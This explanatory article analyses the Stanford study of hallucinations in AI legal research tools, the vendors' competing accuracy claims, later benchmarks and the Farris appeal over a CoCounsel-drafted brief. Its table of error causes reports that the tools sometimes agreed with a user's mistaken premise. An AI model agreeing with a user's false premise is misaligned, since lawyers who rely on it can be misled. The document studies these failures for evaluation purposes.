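The tools list the documents they retrieve, but not the exact passages the language model receives. The researchers compared these lists with the answers and assigned likely causes to each hallucination. One hallucination could have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

| Share of each tool's hallucinations | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
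|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Poor retrieval means the search missed the best sources. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. It also used a source that did not apply when it answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case about tax court deadlines.

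In a reasoning error, the tool has a relevant document but misreads it. For example, Westlaw wrote that a court had recognized players' intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*. In the passage it cited, the court was only describing an announcement by the company that ran the game.

Because Westlaw hallucinated more often, these shares are easier to compare as numbers of answers. Poor retrieval contributed to about 13 of Westlaw's hallucinations and 16 of Lexis+ AI's, while reasoning errors contributed to about 40 of Westlaw's and 10 of Lexis+ AI's. On these questions, Westlaw's search seems to have worked about as well as its competitor's, and nearly all of the gap seems to have come from how the model used the documents. The researchers could only infer the causes, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but a four-to-one difference in reasoning errors is hard to dismiss.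 It is also evidence against the idea that good legal content is enough to prevent errors.

### Did longer answers make Westlaw look worse?

Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, not counting refusals. Since a single false statement made an answer incorrect, a longer answer had more chances to be wrong. Magesh and colleagues offered this as a partial explanation but did not calculate how large the effect might be. LawSites described the explanation as speculation.

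We can roughly estimate the effect of length by assuming that every word carries the same small, independent risk of error and that every answer is of average length. At 350 words, 67% of Westlaw's answers were free of hallucinations. At 219 words, the share would have been 0.67^(219/350), or about 78%, which gives a hallucination rate of about 22%. Length would then explain about 11 of the 16 percentage points between the two tools.

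These assumptions are crude. Errors cluster, because a tool that starts from the wrong case may get the whole answer wrong, even if the answer is short. The 33% rate also includes refusals in its denominator, while the average lengths exclude them. If only full answers are counted, the same method reduces Westlaw's rate from 44% to 30%, still well above the 21% for Lexis+ AI. In both calculations, length could account for more than half of the gap but not all of it.

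The results for Ask Practical Law AI suggest that even this may give answer length too much weight. It wrote the shortest answers of the three legal tools, yet 46% of its full answers were hallucinated, a slightly higher share than Westlaw's. Length is also a weak defense because a lawyer has to check every statement in a long answer before relying on it.

### Limits of the test

The sample was small because the researchers had to enter the questions and grade the answers by hand. The LexisNexis terms of service prohibited automated access. With 202 questions, they could detect large differences between tools but not small ones, and their results for particular types of question are only suggestive.

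The results also describe the products as they were in the spring of 2024. The researchers noticed answers changing during the study, especially from Lexis+ AI. They did not rerun Lexis+ AI when they added Westlaw, so they compared Westlaw as it was in late May with a version of Lexis+ AI that LexisNexis had already replaced. If the newer version was better, the comparison was unfair to LexisNexis.

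Both companies have since moved on to other products, and lawyers can't judge those by the 2024 rates. Newer research on other systems suggests that hallucination rates may vary widely. In 2026 Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli tested eight legal RAG systems on European data protection law and on a national civil law in French. The best systems hallucinated in fewer than 10% of responses and the worst in nearly half.

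The study's most serious limit is that the researchers made the questions hard on purpose. They wanted to know whether RAG had solved hallucination, as the marketing suggested. They say their rates do not estimate how often lawyers get hallucinated answers in practice. Only the companies know what lawyers usually ask. So the study does not show that a third of the answers Westlaw gave its customers were wrong.

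Still, hard questions do not fully explain Westlaw's result. Twenty of the questions asked only for a settled legal rule, which a law student could look up. Westlaw hallucinated on nine of them, Lexis+ AI on none, and GPT-4, a general chatbot without a database, on one. Twenty questions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The researchers did not measure how useful the tools were overall, but they thought Lexis+ AI and Westlaw often gave high-quality answers and could be valuable at the start of a research project. Westlaw, for instance, correctly explained how the Supreme Court had rejected a rigid test for whether an invention is too obvious to patent.

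### Publication and data

Magesh and colleagues posted the revised version on arXiv, a public archive of preprints, on 30 May 2024, with a note that they had updated the manuscript to include Westlaw. It is the only version there, so the archive does not have the one that caused the argument. In the acknowledgments, the researchers thank Dahn, the Westlaw executive whose "nearly zero" claim they had quoted, for helpful comments, though this does not mean that he accepted their findings.

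The journal accepted the paper in March 2025 and published it in April with the same main findings. The researchers did not retest the tools, but they added the counts for each type of question and the check on the 15 reworded questions, which make the results easier to examine.

The researchers also released a random half of the questions, answers and grades on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. They held back the rest because future models might learn public answers in training and do well on the test without being any better at legal research. As a result, outsiders can check only half of the grading. The precaution is also weaker against LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters than against other developers, because the researchers had to type every question into those companies' systems to run the test.

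## The companies' own accuracy figures and how they compare

Dahn responded to the revised version within days in a Thomson Reuters blog post, writing that internal testing of Westlaw AI-Assisted Research showed "an accuracy rate of approximately 90%". The Stanford researchers had measured 42%. LexisNexis also said that its own data showed better results than Stanford's, but gave no number.

### How Thomson Reuters got to 90%

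Dahn said the company tested the tool before and after its release on "hundreds of real-world legal research questions". He said two lawyers graded each answer, and a third, more senior lawyer settled any disagreement. Dahn was "quite surprised" by the Stanford results and suggested that the researchers had used "question types we very rarely or never see". He also conceded that the product could be more explicit with users about its limits.

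Thomson Reuters added some detail in mid-June, in written answers that the trade site Artificial Lawyer published in *Thomson Reuters: GenAI Tool Tested By Stanford "Leverages Innovation in Casetext"*. Its testers considered how helpful an answer was overall and how much harm an error might do. The company said it had traditionally used "hallucination" to mean fabrication, which it rarely saw in the Westlaw tool. It said other errors often appeared "alongside the right answer", and that lawyers who checked primary law and KeyCite, Westlaw's service for tracking whether a case is still good law, would usually catch them quickly.

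The last point is weaker than it sounds. In guidance on testing from Thomson Reuters (2025), Dahn and Dasha Herrmannova, a scientist at the company, wrote that they had seen "plenty of examples" of wrong answers whose cited sources corroborated the mistake. They told researchers to read the answer, read its sources and then check both with traditional research tools. In a made-up example, they estimated that verification would take 10 to 18 minutes. Raghu Ramanathan, the president of the company's legal business, had answered a question about the Stanford results by citing a customer who was probably not doing all three steps, given that the customer's research now took three to five minutes instead of 300.

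### Did anyone outside see the tests?

Thomson Reuters does not appear to have published the questions, answers or grades behind the 90% figure. When Artificial Lawyer asked whether it would, the company replied that it was committed to transparency and turned to its plans for an industry consortium. Ramanathan told Ambrogi (2024), in *New President of Thomson Reuters Legal Segment Says Industry Needs Open Benchmarking*, that "we can make some of that public", referring to the internal testing. The 2025 guidance describes how the company prefers to test but gives no results for its products. Dahn and Herrmannova also wrote that their teams do not follow every recommended step in every test.

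In *There is no free benchmark* (2026), Guha, Zhang and colleagues wrote that differences in the test questions might explain the gap between the two error rates, but that it was "impossible to know" without understanding how the company built its test. They are not entirely neutral, since Ho and Manning also worked on the original study and Neel Guha, the lead author, had once consulted for Casetext.

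Thomson Reuters published test scores in summer 2026 for a language model it had built. According to *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026), on Ambrogi's site LawNext, the company compared the model with ones from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on three legal benchmarks and four general ones. Its model came first on three of the seven. The company planned to use the model first for reviewing large sets of documents, so these scores do not help check a 2024 claim about legal research.

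### Can both figures be honest?

They can, because the two sides measured different things.

| | Stanford researchers | Thomson Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 202, hard on purpose | "Hundreds", modeled on customers' questions |
| Grading | One person per answer, with a second check on 48 answers across all the tools | Two lawyers per answer, with a third for disagreements |
| Mostly right answer with one false statement | Hallucinated | Graders weigh helpfulness and harm |
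| Right answer without sources | Incomplete | Not stated |
| Refusal | Incomplete | Not stated |
| Data released | Half of the questions, answers and grades | Apparently none |
| Result for Westlaw | 42% accurate, 33% hallucinated | About 90% accurate |

Comparing Stanford's 42% accuracy figure for Westlaw with the company's 90% exaggerates the conflict. Of Westlaw's 202 answers in the Stanford test, 51 were incomplete, and the company may not count such answers. Without them, Westlaw's accuracy rises to 85 out of 151, or 56%. Guha and colleagues compare error rates, 33% against 10%. This is fairer, although it assumes that every answer outside the company's 90% was wrong.

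The accuracy figures also depend on where the pass mark is set. Dahn and Herrmannova give the example of a long, careful answer that is right except for the date in one citation. The Stanford researchers would class it as hallucinated, along with an answer that gets the law backwards. Most lawyers would much rather have the first answer, and I think the company is right that a single pass-or-fail score hides this difference.

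But grading would have to be much more lenient to close the gap. Even with the incomplete answers excluded, the company's graders would need to pass 51 of the 66 answers that the Stanford team classed as hallucinated to reach 90% accuracy. Some of those answers were plainly wrong on the main point. One Westlaw answer was that a federal policy against "fleeting expletives" in broadcasts was arbitrary and capricious, although the Supreme Court had held that it was not. Four of the ten Westlaw errors that Magesh and colleagues printed were the opposite of a court's holding. They chose those ten as illustrations, so the share among all 66 may be lower. Anyone can regrade the half of the answers that the researchers released by the company's more lenient standard, but only Thomson Reuters can regrade the answers from its own tests by the Stanford standard.

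Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Thomson Reuters's figures and Stanford's. Thomson Reuters calculates that a 10% error rate has a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points either way when measured on 500 questions, and 5.9 points when measured on 100. Unreliable grading widens those margins, but Stanford's grading does not look unusually unreliable. Dahn and Herrmannova report that Thomson Reuters's own lawyers disagree about 25% of the time on answers to complex questions, whereas the Stanford graders disagreed on about 15% of the answers they checked twice. These figures are not strictly comparable because the questions and grading scales differed. The procedure Thomson Reuters describes is better than Stanford's in that two people grade every answer. The company also recommends hiding which product wrote each answer when testers compare several products.

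### Were the questions unusual?

Dahn's explanation was that the researchers had asked questions customers rarely ask. Legaltech News, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *Updated Stanford Report Finds High Hallucination Rates On Westlaw AI*, connected his remarks to the questions intended to trick the tools. If he meant the 22 false-premise questions, on which the tools did best, he was wrong about their effect. Even if Westlaw had hallucinated on all 22, it would still have hallucinated on 44 of the other 180 questions, or 24%.

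He may have meant, more broadly, that the test included questions lawyers rarely ask these tools. Few lawyers use Westlaw to answer practice bar exam questions, and the name of the judge who wrote an opinion is easy to look up without AI. This argument is more plausible, but the results give it limited support. Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations in every category of question. Hallucination rates were slightly higher on questions about particular places and times, which lawyers do ask, and remained high on general research. Westlaw had trouble even with simple questions about settled rules.

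The company's own guidance weakens the argument. Dahn and Herrmannova wrote that simple questions with clear-cut answers do not reflect well how AI in Westlaw is mostly used. If customers mostly ask harder questions, it is not obvious why the tool would do so much better for them.

Still, the Stanford rate was not meant as an estimate for everyday use. Thomson Reuters can see what its customers ask, and it may have tuned the tool for those questions. The most likely explanation for the gap is a mix of easier questions and more lenient grading. Only the company has the data needed to determine how much each contributed.

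### LexisNexis and the study it advertised

Pfeifer told Law360 that LexisNexis's own data pointed to a lower hallucination rate, but he gave no figure or method, so there is less to test than in Thomson Reuters's case.

In its post dated 1 June, LexisNexis also said its late-April upgrade included an improved retrieval system, which picks out the main concepts in a question before searching. It promised further improvements "on a week-by-week basis". The upgrade may well have helped, but LexisNexis published no before-and-after results.

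The same post advertised the comparison with Ask Practical Law AI from the study's first version, although the revised version was already out. The post gave Lexis+ AI's 65% accuracy but omitted its 17% hallucination rate. LexisNexis may have written the post before the revision came out, but the newer comparison with Westlaw was fairer and still favored Lexis+ AI.

Advertising the 65% while disputing the 17% is also awkward, because the same graders produced both figures from the same answers. A company could accept one and reject the other without contradiction if it objected only to the definition of hallucination, and Pfeifer did say that the definition was broad. But he also claimed a lower rate without saying which definition he had used.

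### Reactions to the revised version

The new figures changed the tone of the coverage. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* asked how a company that serves lawyers could sell a product that was only 42% accurate. It said it was understandable that Thomson Reuters wanted to move on, but that the two sets of results were too far apart for that.

Lambert, who had led the criticism of the first version, reviewed the update on 3 Geeks and a Law Blog. He still objected to the team's behavior, but he called the updated research "rigorous and insightful" and did not accuse the researchers of cherry-picking. He warned readers about the strict pass mark and wrote that the prompts "often included false statements", which overstates the role of the false-premise questions. He advised the companies to take the findings seriously even if they had since updated their products,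 and to stop "bending themselves into pretzels" to advertise some version of "hallucination-free".

Ho wanted public benchmarks, shared tests that would let buyers compare products. He told Lerner that academics should not have to substantiate companies' claims, and that law firms should use their purchasing power to demand evidence. Otherwise, he feared "a race to the bottom" in which the companies with the most grandiose marketing would capture the market.

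Ramanathan agreed with some of this. He told Ambrogi that some customers were asking more questions because of the study and that the burden of proof on the industry had "gone up a little bit", which he thought healthy. But he found the results "incongruent" with what customers told him. Customer satisfaction is decent evidence that a tool saves time but weaker evidence that it is accurate, since users who miss an error have no reason to complain.

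### The consortium

Dahn had offered in his post to explore a consortium with the Stanford team to develop and maintain benchmarks. Ramanathan said universities, law firms and law associations should run the tests, because the industry would not trust "any individual vendor" with its own benchmark. By mid-June, Thomson Reuters said it was in early talks with Stanford, law firms and other technology companies, and LexisNexis had told Artificial Lawyer that it would be happy to join in.

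There is no sign that the group ever formed. Two years later, Guha and colleagues still treat a consortium as a proposal. Their model is MLPerf, which academics and large companies set up in 2018 to standardize tests of machine-learning hardware. For law, they propose that public bodies help choose the tasks, academics design the tests, and law firms contribute money and expertise. They say the consortium might be difficult to sustain because firms that pay for results may want to keep them from competitors, and other firms can benefit from anything published without paying.

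By February 2025, Ramanathan had become less supportive of simple accuracy scores. In an article summarized in Thomson Reuters' *Beauty Is in the AI of the Beholder* (2025), he argued that "one-dimensional metrics" were an unreliable measure of a research tool's value, since lawyers have to check the answers anyway. This is a reasonable argument for also measuring how quickly and accurately lawyers work with the tools, but not for keeping the simpler figures private.

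### Independent tests since 2024

The closest match to the promised benchmark came from Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models. Its announcement, carried in LegalTechTalk's *Vals AI, the LLM evaluator, Announces a Market-First Legal AI Benchmarking Study*, listed Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis as participants. Eight law firms supplied questions and reference answers.

In the first report, from February 2025, Vals AI gave results on four tasks for CoCounsel, the assistant Thomson Reuters had acquired with Casetext. CoCounsel scored 89.6% on questions about supplied documents, 77.2% on summaries, 73.2% on extracting data and 78% on building chronologies. On the first three, it beat a group of lawyers working without AI. None of the four tasks was legal research. Thomson Reuters has since publicized the results in *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work*, which calls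 independent benchmarking "crucial".

LexisNexis withdrew from its three document tasks after Vals AI had written the report, as the rules allowed. Poor scores are only one possible reason for the withdrawal. The company stayed signed up for legal research, which Vals AI had decided to cover in a separate study.

Neither company was in that study when it came out in October 2025. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that spokespeople for both confirmed they had not opted in but did not say why. vLex had agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the test was not designed for enterprise tools. Ambrogi thought the absence of the three largest platforms weakened the study, though he did not blame Vals AI.

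Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) covers three smaller legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, along with ChatGPT. Law firms helped write 200 questions typical of private practice, and lawyers and librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. The four products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, compared with 71% for lawyers working without AI. The legal products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources.

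These results give the 90% figure some indirect support because they make a high score on realistic questions more believable. They do not confirm it, because the products were different and about a year newer, the graders could give partial credit, and the questions came with hints about which jurisdiction's law to search. Vals AI also lets companies withdraw before publication, and some participants are its customers, so its published scores may make the industry look better than it is.

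No independent test of either company's legal research tool seems to have appeared since the Stanford study. In Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026), Ho said that "we know surprisingly little" about how legal AI systems perform.

### United States v. Farris

However, a federal appeals court has described what went wrong in one brief drafted with CoCounsel. John Farris had pleaded guilty to federal charges in Kentucky and was appealing a sentence that was lengthened because he had played a leading role in drug trafficking. In *United States v. Farris*, decided on 3 April 2026, the Sixth Circuit put his appeal aside to deal with his court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe. The judges had become suspicious because the file name of Howe's main brief was "CoCounsel Skill Results".

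All the sources cited in the brief were real, but three of its quotations do not appear in them. The brief also misdescribed two earlier decisions. According to the brief, the court in *United States v. Washington* had reversed a sentence increase of the kind Farris was fighting, but the court had upheld it. Also according to the brief, the court in *United States v. Anthony* had rejected such an increase for lack of evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone. In fact, the defendant had conceded that he did, and the court rejected the increase because of how the trial court had counted participants.

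Howe told the court that a member of his staff had uploaded case documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, and that he had then worked on it for six hours. He admitted that AI had generated the false quotations and that he had failed to check them. The judges refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. They cited Magesh and colleagues in warning lawyers that AI tools carry risks even when they come from "trusted legal technology providers".

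If Howe's account is accurate, CoCounsel was still producing serious errors after his office acquired it in August 2025. The misdescribed cases resemble the errors in the Stanford study, in which a tool cited a real authority for something the authority does not hold. The invented quotations would count as fabrications even under Thomson Reuters's narrow 2024 definition.

The opinion is less informative about why the errors occurred, because the judges relied on Howe's explanation and did not reproduce the original CoCounsel draft or any response from Thomson Reuters. Drafting a brief from uploaded documents is also a different task from answering a research question, and CoCounsel was a later product than the one the Stanford team tested. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) links the case to the study but cautions that the researchers seem to have tested older versions.

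One case also cannot give an error rate, because that would require knowing how many briefs lawyers had drafted with CoCounsel and how many of the drafts contained errors, including drafts that lawyers corrected before filing. *Farris* came to light because the brief was bad and its file name revealed the use of CoCounsel. Judges have no reason to write opinions about CoCounsel briefs with accurate quotations, and they may not notice every brief with false ones.
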